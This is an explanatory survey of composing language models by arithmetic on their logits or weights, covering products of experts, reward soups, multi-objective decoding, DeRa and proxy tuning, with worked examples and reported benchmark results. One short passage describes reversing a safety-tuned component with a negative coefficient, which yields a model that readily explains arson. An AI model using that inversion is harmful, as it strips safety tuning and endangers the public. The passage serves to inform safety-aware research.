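# Composing behaviors through arithmetic on the outputs and weights of separately finetuned models

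## Models, logits and what it means to add them

Composing language models by arithmetic means building a new model out of existing ones without further training. The builder takes several finetuned copies of one model, such as one trained further on medical text and another on polite refusal, and adds together either the scores that the copies give to each possible next word or the numbers stored inside them. The copies are the components, the number that multiplies a component's contribution is its coefficient, and the result is the composed model. This approach is attractive mostly because changing a coefficient costs almost nothing, whereas getting a slightly different mix of traits through training requires another run, which is expensive and sometimes unstable.

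Any two lists of numbers of the same length can be added, but whether the sum behaves like both components at once depends on what the numbers represent. This section therefore starts with how a language model produces text.

### How a model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. To generate text, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 draws, each depending on all the earlier ones.

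The network inside the model does not put out probabilities directly. It puts out a logit for each token, a raw score that can be any real number, positive or negative. A function named softmax then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(logit j)

In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

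Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio between their tokens' probabilities. The gap of 0.3 between "all" and "the" makes "all" about 1.35 times as probable, regardless of the other tokens' logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the division cancels it. A logit is therefore the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that softmax cancels. Adding two models' logits amounts to adding their log probabilities, which multiplies the probabilities because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

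Multiplying the logits by a number raises each probability to that power, before the division that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A familiar example is the temperature setting on a chatbot. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit, which squares the probabilities and, after the division, raises "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. A coefficient scales one component's contribution in the same way.

### Finetuning and the reference model

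A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets. Current models have anywhere from under a billion to many trillions of weights. Training starts with a long run of next-token prediction on web text, followed by shorter runs that teach the model to follow instructions, match human preferences, and reason through problems with checkable answers. Finetuning is any training that starts from weights that already work and uses narrower data or a narrower goal. It produces a second set of weights with the same shape as the first and usually close to it in value.

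The reference model is the model from which all the components were finetuned. It need not be a raw pretrained model. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) started their text experiments from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7b and ran reinforcement learning from there separately for each trait.

The log-ratio measures how much finetuning changed the probability of a text, using the reference model as a baseline. It is the natural log of the finetuned model's probability minus the natural log of the reference model's. A log-ratio of zero means that finetuning left the probability unchanged, and about 0.69 means that the probability doubled. The log-ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Most composition methods add these changes to the reference model, which is importantly different from adding the finetuned models themselves.

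### Multiplying and averaging

There are two obvious ways to combine two probability distributions. Averaging them gives a mixture. Multiplying them token by token and rescaling the result to sum to one gives a product of experts, the name used in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002).

Sampling from a mixture means picking one of the models at random and letting it generate. A mixture cannot be sharper than its sharpest member, but a product can be much sharper than any of its members, because each can constrain a different aspect of the output. In Hinton's example for sentences, one expert covers tense agreement, another covers number agreement between subject and verb, and a third covers the order of size and color adjectives. Each expert alone gives a lot of probability to bad sentences, but the product still works as long as the experts give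 it to different bad sentences.

Now take a vocabulary of three tokens, a reference model, and two components finetuned from it.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Component A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Component B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A divided by reference | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| B divided by reference | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Reference times both ratios | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
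| The same, rescaled to sum to one | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Plain average of A and B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Finetuning A halved token 1's probability, multiplied token 2's by 2.5 and left token 3's unchanged. Finetuning B did the same with tokens 2 and 3 swapped. Adding both log-ratios to the reference's log probabilities multiplies the reference probabilities by both ratios, which is the same as multiplying A's probabilities by B's and dividing by the reference's. The results sum to 1.15, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about (0.13, 0.43, 0.43).

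The odds of token 2 against token 1 show that the composed model applies both changes in full. These odds are 1 to 3 in the reference model. A multiplied them by 5, and B doubled them by halving the probability of token 1. In the composed model they are 10 to 3, so they have been multiplied by both factors. The average multiplies them by only 3.5, which is less than A's factor alone. Both finetuning runs cut the probability of token 1 from 0.6 to 0.3, and the average leaves it at 0.3, the same as after one run. When only one run raised a token's probability, the average keeps half of the increase.

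The division by the reference is easy to forget. Multiply A by B without it and the answer is (0.31, 0.34, 0.34), hardly different from the average. Each component still carries the reference's original lean toward token 1, so the bare product counts that lean twice. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the general formula, with a coefficient for each component:

composed ∝ reference × (A / reference)^a × (B / reference)^b

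The sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling". When a and b are both 1, the formula is the calculation in the table. When they sum to 1, the reference cancels out, and setting each to one half gives (0.32, 0.34, 0.34). Coefficients that sum to 1 therefore produce a compromise between the components, which may be what the builder wants, but they don't apply both changes at full strength.

Ratios are useful here because they cannot go below zero and because they match how a common kind of reinforcement learning changes a model, as the theory of combined rewards shows. Adding the changes in probability instead, as A plus B minus the reference, would also count each change once, but it can produce negative probabilities. In this example it gives (0, 0.5, 0.5). Token 1 gets zero probability, and its value would be negative if either component had lowered it any further.

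### When the models disagree

Suppose B had been trained to avoid token 2 and gave (0.499, 0.001, 0.5). The average of A and B would still produce token 2 a quarter of the time, while the composed model would produce it about 0.3 percent of the time. Hinton (2013) describes this as a veto in the lecture slides *Approximate inference in Energy-Based Models*. Any expert in a product can rule out an outcome by giving it a probability of zero, whereas a new member of a mixture can only dilute what the others do. A component meant to prevent something should have this power. But an expert that is confident and wrong has it too, so Hinton warns against overconfident experts.

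Dividing by the reference adds a second source of surprising results that a pure product does not have. Suppose the reference produces a token once in a thousand draws, and each of two finetuning runs raises that to 3 percent while scaling all other tokens down by the same proportion. Each run has multiplied the token's probability by 30. The composed model applies both factors and, after rescaling, produces the token about 49 percent of the time. This is the correct result of the sum, even though the token was rare in every model that went into it. Models also estimate very small probabilities least reliably, so part of such a factor of 30 may be noise in the reference's estimate.

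Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared products and averages in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They sort combination rules into two families. Consensus-seeking rules, such as the product, give zero probability to anything that even one model gives zero. Coverage-seeking rules, such as the average, give some probability to anything that at least one model allows. The experiments paired either two prompts for the same model or two different models, on tasks that included writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems. The combinations generally beat the better member of the pair, except on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and the consensus-seeking rules did better than averaging. If a mixture draws each whole answer from one of its members, its expected accuracy is the weighted average of theirs, so it cannot exceed that of the best member.

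This is good evidence for multiplying over averaging, but weaker evidence about adding finetuning changes, because the pairs were not finetuned copies of one reference and the exponents summed to 1. The closest match to the three-token example is a theoretical result in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026), about components finetuned from a shared background model. One component replaces every "A" in a string with "B", and another replaces every "C" with "D". The composed model performs both replacements if each component matches the background everywhere outside its own part of the text, a condition that real finetuning runs seldom meet so neatly. Where a component has changed nothing, its ratio is 1, so multiplying by it leaves the other component's change intact.

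### Outputs or weights

The arithmetic above operates on outputs. At every step, the program runs the reference and all the components on the text so far, adds their logits with the chosen coefficients, and samples a token. The models can differ in size and internal design, but they must share a vocabulary unless the program translates between vocabularies. The drawback is that every model in the sum has to run for every token.

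The alternative is to add the weights once, beforehand, and run a single network. This adds no computation during generation, but it requires access to the weights and components with identical architectures. It also only approximates adding logits, because a network's logits are a nonlinear function of its weights. Any smooth function is nearly linear for small changes, so adding two small weight changes comes close to adding the two logit changes they cause. As the weight changes grow, so do the cross-effects between them. Rame and colleagues similarly argue that averaging weights approximates averaging the models' predictions while the weights stay close together, and that starting from the same pretrained model keeps them close. Averaging weights fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

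Both branches are recent, but the idea behind them is older. Hinton published the product of experts around the turn of the century and trained the experts together. Later methods appeal because they combine finished specialists with no joint training. In the simulations Hinton reported in 2002, however, experts that had first specialized separately were far more likely to end up in a poor solution than experts that started out vague and learned jointly.

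Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) developed output arithmetic for language models in *DEXPERTS*. They added to a base model's logits the difference between the logits of an "expert" finetuned on desirable text and an "anti-expert" finetuned on undesirable text, such as toxic comments. They first removed the base model's unlikely tokens to keep the addition from making them too likely. A year later, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) applied arithmetic to weights in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtracted a model's original weights from its finetuned weights and found that they could add or negate the resulting "task vectors". Rame and colleagues' reward soups (2023) average the weights of models trained on different rewards, with the proportions chosen after training. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) added the difference between a small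 model's tuned and untuned logits to the logits of a much larger model, without training the larger model.

In the newest work, from September 2026, Hamidieh and colleagues used the formula and existing finetuned models to estimate what reinforcement learning on a new reward would produce. They fitted the coefficients by regression on a small set of scored samples.

### What a builder has to decide

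The decisions come in roughly this order, and a mistake in an early one is hard to repair later.

1. Which changes should the sum contain? Combining several rewards, carrying a small model's finetuning over to a large one, and turning a single trait up or down each need a different formula.
2. Which components will supply them, and what exactly is their reference model? A log-ratio taken against the wrong starting checkpoint picks up every difference between the two checkpoints, wanted or not.
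3. Will the arithmetic happen on outputs or on weights? Often access settles it. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through an interface that revealed only the 100 most probable tokens at each step, which rules out touching the weights.
4. What are the coefficients? Their signs and sizes matter, and so does whether they sum to 1. Ilharco and colleagues chose theirs on validation data held back from training.
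5. For sums of outputs, how will the program draw text? Combining the models token by token is cheap, but it does not sample exactly from the product over whole texts, which is hard to do.
6. How far does the composed model depart from what the components' separate effects predict, and is it still safe? Passing a safety test separately does not settle this for the components' sum: in the 3 percent example, two components that rarely produce a token combine into a model that produces it half the time.

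## Mixing the outputs of models trained on different rewards

Under ideal conditions, if the components were trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the product formula gives exactly the model that training on a weighted sum of their rewards would have produced.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward function is often another model that imitates human ratings. It can mistakenly give bad responses high scores, and training on the score alone tends to make those responses more likely, a failure known as reward hacking.

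The KL penalty limits this by charging the model for moving away from the reference. The KL divergence between the two is the average log-ratio over responses that the finetuned model itself writes, so training maximizes

average of (reward − beta × log-ratio)

A large beta keeps the model near the reference, and a small one lets it chase the reward further.

This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write ref(y) for the reference model's probability of a response y, and r(y) for the reward. Define a new distribution, here called the target:

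target(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) / Z

Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(r(y) / beta) over all possible responses, which makes the target's probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = beta × log(target(y) / ref(y)) + beta × log Z

Now substitute this for the reward in the training objective. If p is the model in training, its log-ratio is log(p(y) / ref(y)), the reference cancels, and the objective becomes

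beta × log Z − beta × average of log(p(y) / target(y))

Training cannot change the first term. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between p and the target, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible model is therefore the target, whose probabilities are the reference model's multiplied by exp(reward / beta) and normalized.

The rearranged equation also shows that an optimally trained model's log-ratio is its reward divided by beta, apart from a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. Anyone who has the model and its reference can therefore recover the reward from their probabilities.

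### From one reward to a weighted sum

Suppose component A is optimal for reward r_A and component B for reward r_B, with the same reference and beta. The builder wants the optimum for a × r_A + b × r_B.

1. By the result above, that optimum is proportional to ref × exp((a × r_A + b × r_B) / beta).
2. The exponential of a sum is a product, so this equals ref × exp(r_A / beta)^a × exp(r_B / beta)^b.
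3. Because A is optimal for its own reward, exp(r_A / beta) equals (A / ref) × Z_A, and the same goes for B.
4. Z_A and Z_B are the same for every response, so rescaling removes them.

This leaves the product formula, ref × (A / ref)^a × (B / ref)^b. The reward functions no longer appear in it, so the builder needs only the trained models.

An example with three possible responses, a uniform reference and a beta of 1 shows the identity at work.

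| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Reward A | ln 4 | ln 2 | 0 |
| Component A | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Reward B | 0 | ln 4 | ln 2 |
| Component B | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| Half of each reward, added | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| Composed model, a = b = 1/2 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

Component A ranks response 1 first, but B ranks it last. Response 2 is first for B and second for A, and it has the highest probability in the composed model. Training on the averaged reward would give the same last row. Exponentiating the averaged rewards of 0.69, 1.04 and 0.35 gives 2, 2.83 and 1.41, which rescale to 0.32, 0.45 and 0.23.

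Setting both coefficients to 1 instead gives (0.29, 0.57, 0.14). Doubling every coefficient has the same effect as halving beta, so the coefficients' total sets how far the composed model moves from the reference, while their proportions set the trade-off between the rewards.

### Multi-objective decoding

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this identity into a method called multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, MOD adds the component models' logits, using coefficients that sum to 1, and takes the highest-scoring token. The identity applies to whole responses, so choosing one token at a time is an approximation. MOD does not need to compute Z because it looks for a single best response, and Z does not affect which response ranks first.

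Shi and colleagues also extended the identity to penalties other than KL. Many penalties are the average of f(p / ref) over the reference's responses, where f is a convex function. Ordinary KL uses f(x) = x log x. For a suitable f, the derivative f′ converts a component's probability ratio into its reward, up to scale and a constant. We can therefore combine the components by applying f′ to each ratio, taking the weighted sum, applying the inverse of f′ and multiplying by the reference. With KL, f′ is a logarithm and the result is the product. With forward KL, which swaps the two models' roles, the result is a weighted harmonic mean, 1 / (a/A + b/B), before rescaling.

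The recipe fails for penalties that let a component drop a response entirely. The clearest case is having no penalty. Suppose reward A gives response 1 a score of 1 and response 2 a score of −1, reward B does the reverse, and both give 0.5 to response 3 and 0 to response 4. Response 3 has the highest average reward. But component A always produces response 1 and component B always produces response 2, so their outputs don't distinguish response 3 from response 4. The KL penalty prevents this by keeping the probability of every response the reference could produce above zero, so its reward can still be recovered from the component's probabilities.

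The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and Alpaca models. Shi and colleagues varied the coefficients and plotted the average score on one reward against the score on the other. On summarization, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, MOD's curve was generally above the curves for reward soups, which average the components' weights, and for models retrained for each trade-off. On assistant dialogue, MOD outperformed reward soups for every pair among helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, but retrained models balanced harmlessness and humor better than MOD did.

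The paper's best-known number, a 12.8 percent gain over soups, comes from combining all three assistant rewards equally, where MOD averaged 0.44 and soups 0.39. Soups won at three of the ten settings tested, all of which gave helpfulness a coefficient of at least 0.4. At all ten settings, one of the three specialists alone had a higher weighted score than MOD. With equal coefficients, the humor model averaged 0.66.

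This is consistent with the theory, in which the composed model maximizes reward minus penalty rather than reward alone. When the coefficients sum to 1, the components' log-ratios partly cancel, so the composed model tends to stay closer to the reference than the specialists do. Its advantage is balance, but it can lose more on one reward than it gains on the others. Compared with the humor model, the equal mix gained 0.26 in helpfulness and 0.05 in harmlessness but lost 0.97 in humor. Raising the sum of the coefficients should recover some reward, but it would also increase the risk of reward hacking.

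Another experiment combined a 7-billion-weight coding model with two 13-billion-weight models, one tuned for safety and one for general answer quality. With coefficients of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the composed model scored 7.9 to 33.3 percent higher than the coding model on tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding, and its rate of toxic output was 0.58 percent, compared with the coding model's 5 percent. The general-quality model scored higher than the composed model in mathematics (49.5 against 44), and the safety model produced no toxic output. With nearly equal coefficients, the composed model's coding score fell to 22, lower than the score of any of the three models alone.

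MOD also accepts negative coefficients, which reverse a reward. With a coefficient of −4 on the component trained for harmlessness and 5 on the one trained for helpfulness, the combined model enthusiastically answered a question about arson. Anyone who has a safety-tuned component and can set its coefficient can therefore use it to make a harmful model.

### Later tests of MOD

Later work has mostly used MOD as a baseline. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with soups and with its own method, in which a single small model learns all the trade-offs jointly and then steers a frozen Alpaca-7B. The paper scored each method by hypervolume, which for two rewards is the area of all score pairs that at least one of the method's settings matches or beats. On helpfulness and harmlessness, soups reached 69.8, MOD 90.0 and the jointly trained model 113.4. *UniARM* (2026) repeated the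 comparison on the same data and base model and found 68.5 for soups, 88.7 for MOD and 129.2 for a newer jointly trained model.

The methods rank in the same order in both setups, although the setups are so similar that they count for less than two independent tests. The ranking suggests that mixing outputs works better than averaging weights, and that both lose some performance that joint training can recover. Their advantage is modularity, since a new reward requires one new component, whereas a jointly trained model must relearn all the trade-offs.

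*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for MOD. It tested six methods on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using components finetuned from a Qwen2.5-7B model, and MOD came last. MOD refused 66.6 percent of prompts, against 29.9 percent for the untouched model, and its combined score was 0.47, against 0.71 for soups. One reason to distrust this comparison is that MOD and soups should both reduce to the same single component when one reward gets all the weight, yet their scores still differed. MOD scored 0.49 and soups 0.69 with all the weight on helpfulness, and 0.46 and 0.72 with all of it on honesty. Something other than the method of combining models must have caused these gaps, so the result is weak evidence about the product rule.

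### One aligned model and a dial

The identity is useful even with a single component. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used it to change the strength of the KL penalty after training, a method they named DeRa. Developers normally find a good beta by training several models and comparing them, which is expensive. DeRa trains one and adds logits at each step:

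dial × aligned model's logits + (1 − dial) × reference model's logits

If the aligned model is optimal for some beta, the result approximates the optimum for beta / dial. A dial of 0 gives the reference model and 1 gives the aligned model, while 0.5 doubles the penalty and 2 halves it. In the three-response example, setting component A's dial to 2 squares its probabilities and renormalizes them to (0.76, 0.19, 0.05), exactly what training with a beta of 0.5 would have produced.

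Liu and colleagues compared DeRa with models retrained at each penalty. For summaries of Reddit posts, they started with a model trained with a penalty (beta) of 0.1 and varied DeRa's mixing weight from 0.5 to 10. A larger language model judged the summaries, and DeRa's win rates stayed close to those of the retrained models across the range. The sweep also showed that the summarization model's original penalty had been too strong. On the chat model Zephyr-7b, a mixing weight of 0.5 kept most of the chat quality, so they retrained the model with the penalty doubled. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, against 7.37 for the original, and did better at school mathematics.

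Between 0 and 1, the dial interpolates between two working models. Beyond 1 it extrapolates, which can cause two problems. The first is reward hacking, which would also appear in a model retrained with an equally weak penalty. In a toy task that rewarded summaries only for having the right length, summary quality fell for both DeRa and the retrained models as the penalty weakened. The second is that the extrapolation itself can fail. When the task was to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding claims, setting the dial to 2 reduced the additions, but at 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

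The second problem is that the approximation gets worse as the dial rises. The aligned model is never exactly optimal, and a dial of 10 multiplies its logits, including their errors, by 10 and subtracts 9 times the reference model's logits. DeRa and the retrained models were also compared on how often they gave the human-preferred summary in a pair the higher average log probability per token. On this measure, the gap between them widened as the dial rose. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave a clear refusal at 1 and a garbled one at 10. Agreement in win rates therefore does not show that DeRa has reproduced the retrained model's probabilities.

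*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in image generators, applying the dial at each of the steps by which such a model turns noise into a picture. The researchers trained the image model SDXL at six penalty strengths and used the more weakly penalized models to imitate the more strongly penalized ones. With the dial between 0 and 1, scores on an automatic measure of human preference differed from the retrained model's by 0.00036 on average, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0014 in the scores themselves. Moderate settings above 1 still gave results like those of models trained with a weaker penalty, but higher settings degraded the images and produced artifacts like those of reward hacking. The dial is therefore a good way to search for a penalty strength when the setting is between 0 and 1, but a promising setting well above 1 is better confirmed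 by retraining.

### What the identity assumes

The derivation assumes that all components share the same reference model and beta, and that each is trained to its optimum. Real components meet these conditions only approximately, and each violation has a different effect.

**Shared reference.** When the coefficients sum to 1, the reference cancels out of the formula, so the program runs without an error even if A and B started from different models. Substituting each component's own optimum into the formula shows that the program then computes the best model for the combined reward, with a penalty for departing from a product of the two starting models. This may be acceptable if the starting models are similar. The shared-reference formula describes the experiment with the coding model at best loosely, since models of 7 and 13 billion weights cannot have started from the same model. If the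 starting models differ and the coefficients do not sum to 1, the builder has to divide by some reference, and any choice is wrong for at least one component.

**Matching beta.** Suppose component B in the example had been trained with a beta of 0.5. It would give (0.05, 0.76, 0.19), and mixing it half and half with A would give (0.21, 0.59, 0.21), as if reward B counted twice. If the betas are known, multiplying each coefficient by its component's beta and dividing by the beta wanted for the composed model corrects this. Here B's coefficient drops from one half to one quarter. The coefficients then sum to three quarters, so the reference stays in the formula, raised to the power of one quarter.

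Equal betas do not give rewards equal influence if the rewards have different scales, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta. Karmakar and colleagues measured this in three components trained with the same beta by comparing how widely each component's per-token log-ratios varied across competing continuations of a text. The spreads for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty were about 6.4 to 4.5 to 1, so equal coefficients gave the three rewards 52, 39 and 9 percent of the influence. Their method first rescales the components to equal spread. Without rescaling, its honesty score fell from 0.66 to 0.41 while safety hardly changed, although that test also removed rescaling elsewhere in the system. Some training recipes discard the reward's scale, as Hamidieh and colleagues note of theirs, and then the recorded beta is not enough to determine the coefficients. Measuring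 the spread of the log-ratios is safer than relying on the training settings.

A component that falls short of the optimum for its intended reward is still optimal for another reward, beta times its own log-ratio. The composed model is optimal for a weighted sum of the rewards its components actually learned. If a helpfulness reward favored long answers and the component learned to produce them, the composed model also tends toward longer answers, in proportion to that component's coefficient.

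Shi and colleagues showed that the resulting loss is at most 2 × exp(C) × L. L is the largest gap, over all responses, between a component's log probability and that of its true optimum, and C limits how far the components and their optima are from the reference. Small errors therefore cause limited loss, but the bound is loose in practice because errors can add up across tokens. An error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, makes L at least 5 for a 500-token response.

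They also tried components whose training they had deliberately stopped early. With the product rule, the composed model averaged 59.5 over five measures of answer quality, slightly above the best component's 59.0. It also beat the best component when the components were trained with a penalty called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where the program substituted the product rule to avoid numerical problems. For two other penalties, each with its own combination rule, the composed model scored below the best component. Hamidieh and colleagues tested the product most directly in 2026 by also running reinforcement learning on the combined rewards. The product recovered most of the reward gain once they adjusted its overall strength where the training had discarded the scale.

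## Transferring a small model's finetuning to a larger model

The product formula adds a component's log-ratio to the reference model that the component started from, while proxy tuning adds it to a larger model. A developer who cannot afford to finetune a model with 70 billion weights, or has no access to those weights, can finetune a model with 7 billion and add the resulting change in logits to the large model's logits. Proxy tuning uses the DEXPERTS formula, with the small tuned model as the expert and its untuned version as the anti-expert.

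To produce each token, the program takes these steps:

1. It runs three models on the text so far: the large untuned model, the small tuned model and the small untuned one.
2. It subtracts the small untuned model's logits from the small tuned model's.
3. It adds the difference to the large model's logits, applies softmax and picks a token.
4. It appends that token to the text, which all three models then read at the next step.

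composed logits = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

The large model supplies only its logits. If the other two models are much smaller, running all three takes little more compute than running the large model alone.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the effect with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The table simplifies the paper's example and uses invented probabilities.

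| | Paris | Boston | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small untuned | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Small tuned | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Tuned divided by untuned | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| Large untuned | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Composed | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Neither small model favors the correct city over the wrong one. Tuning only shifted the small model towards answering with a place, raising the probability of both cities equally and cutting that of the year to a sixth. The large model favors the correct city but would most likely answer with the year because it is untuned. The composed model gets its preference for a place from the small pair and its 7 to 1 preference for Paris over Boston entirely from the large model.

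The identity behind multi-objective decoding explains why this can work. If the small model is optimally trained, its log-ratio can be used in place of its reward. Adding that log-ratio to the large model's log-probabilities then gives the optimum for the same reward with the KL penalty measured from the large model, which is the objective for training the large model directly.

The method is weakest in assuming that the small model is optimal. A model that can't distinguish correct proofs from wrong ones can't learn to favor the correct ones, so its log-ratio rewards whatever it did learn, such as working step by step. We should therefore expect a style of answering to transfer better than a skill the small model lacks.

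### Early results with chat models

Mitchell and colleagues named the method emulated fine-tuning and used it to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. Adding the difference between a small finetuned model and its base to a large base model imitates large-scale pretraining followed by small-scale finetuning. Adding the same difference from a large pair of models to a small base model imitates small-scale pretraining followed by large-scale finetuning. They tested both combinations with Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models of 7 to 180 billion weights, using GPT-4 to score answers to everyday requests and to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

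Larger-scale pretraining mostly made the answers more factual, and larger-scale finetuning mostly made them more helpful. Combining a large base model with a small pair closed nearly 70 percent of the factuality gap between the small and large chat models. GPT-4 was a noisy judge, agreeing with human annotators on whether an answer contained any factual error in only 61 of 100 cases, but when the researchers checked 30 disagreements themselves, they sided with GPT-4 in 77 percent of them.

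In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu and colleagues measured how close the sum comes to direct tuning. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B (7 billion weights) as the small pair. On average across five measures of instruction following, mathematics, toxicity and truthfulness, the composed model closed 91 percent of the gap between the base and chat versions of the 13B model, and 88 percent for the 70B model.

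The results behind these averages varied widely by task. At 70B, the composed model closed 97 percent of the gap in instruction following but only 53 percent in mathematics. On open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions, 92.3 percent of its answers were true, compared with 85.8 percent for the directly tuned chat version. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage knowledge from pretraining that proxy tuning preserves.

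The untuned 70B model is also a lenient baseline, because it barely follows instructions. It won 3.7 percent of comparisons on the instruction-following test, while the small chat model won 82.5 percent. Since the builder already has the small tuned model, a stricter test is to measure how much the composed model improves on the best of its component models. In mathematics, the small chat model scored 23.0, the composed model 32.0 and the directly tuned 70B model 51.8, so the composed model closed 31 percent of the gap between the small chat model and the directly tuned one.

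Liu and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-3.5. Its weights were private and its interface returned only the five most probable tokens, so they could test it only on multiple-choice questions. The questions covered news from after the model's training data ended, and the small model was trained on articles retrieved for those questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, even though the small tuned model alone reached only 37.2 percent. A pair of weak models can therefore improve a much stronger one, though the gain here was small and the training data was unrealistically well matched to the questions.

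### Reasoning

Models trained to reason at length write thousands of tokens, trying an approach, checking it and going back when something is wrong. Transferring this behavior is a harder test because the sum has to sustain it over the whole text.

In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to Qwen2.5-32B and called the method ThinkLogit. Their guide was a 1.5B model trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, the average score rose from 35.0 to 42.5, a relative gain of 21.5 percent, while the guide alone averaged 33.1. The score rose from 14.6 to 22.5 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and from 36.9 to 41.8 on graduate-level science questions. Length alone did not explain the gain, since a Qwen2.5-32B model forced to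 write more by replacing its end marker with "Wait" tended to repeat itself without answering better.

Direct training still worked much better. A 32B model trained on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning averaged 60.2, and another trained on only 1,000 examples averaged 51.7. ThinkLogit closed 30 percent of the gap to the first and 45 percent of the gap to the second. The second comparison matters more to a builder, since training on 1,000 examples is quick. Direct training is probably the better choice for anyone who can train the large model.

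Using a stronger 7B guide raised the AIME 2024 score to 35.8, but the comparison omits the 7B guide's own score, so it is unclear how much the 32B model contributed. Zhang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B guide on pairs of answers, one from the guide and one from the large model, where exactly one was correct. This raised the average gain to 24.2 percent, but the training pairs were all mathematical, and the programming score fell slightly, from 54.1 to 52.4.

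In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) transferred only the effect of reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5 models and versions of them trained on mathematics problems. Adding the difference between the trained and base 14B models to the 32B base model recovered 84.8 percent of the gain from direct reinforcement learning, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, while using the 7B pair recovered 63.4 percent. With the 14B pair, the composed model nearly matched direct training on MATH500 (80.7 against 81.3) but fell well short on AIME 2024 (18.3 against 27.6). With the 7B pair, the 32B model averaged 53.7, about the same as the trained 14B model's 53.5.

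The same approach works for models that take images as well as text. In *ProxyThinker*, Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025) guided the 32B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-VL at half strength, using 7B models trained by reinforcement learning on visual problems. One of these guides scored 25.3 on MathVision, a test of mathematics problems with pictures, but it raised the 32B model's score from 38.4 to 40.8, just above the 40.5 of a 32B model trained directly. Because the guide's own score was so low, Xiao and colleagues conclude that it supplied a way of reasoning rather than the answers.

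The next table shows these results on the stricter scale. The third column gives the higher of two scores, the small tuned model's and the large untuned model's. The last column gives the share of the gap between that score and the score from direct training that the composed model closed.

| Large model and small pair | Test | Better part | Composed | Directly trained | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
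| Llama 2 70B, 7B chat pair | Instruction following | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 70% |
| Llama 2 70B, 7B chat pair | Mathematics | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 31% |
| Llama 2 70B, 7B code pair | Programming | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 1.5B reasoning pair | Six benchmarks | 35.0 | 42.5 | 60.2 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 7B pair | Six mathematics benchmarks | 50.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 14B pair | Six mathematics benchmarks | 53.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 51% |
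| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 7B visual pair | Five visual benchmarks | 56.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 7B visual pair | Five visual benchmarks | 57.6 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 45% |

The composed model beat both its parts in every row, but on reasoning it typically closed only a third to a half of the gap to direct training. The 93 percent is less impressive than it looks because direct training improved the 32B visual model by less than two points on average.

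### Why the change carries over
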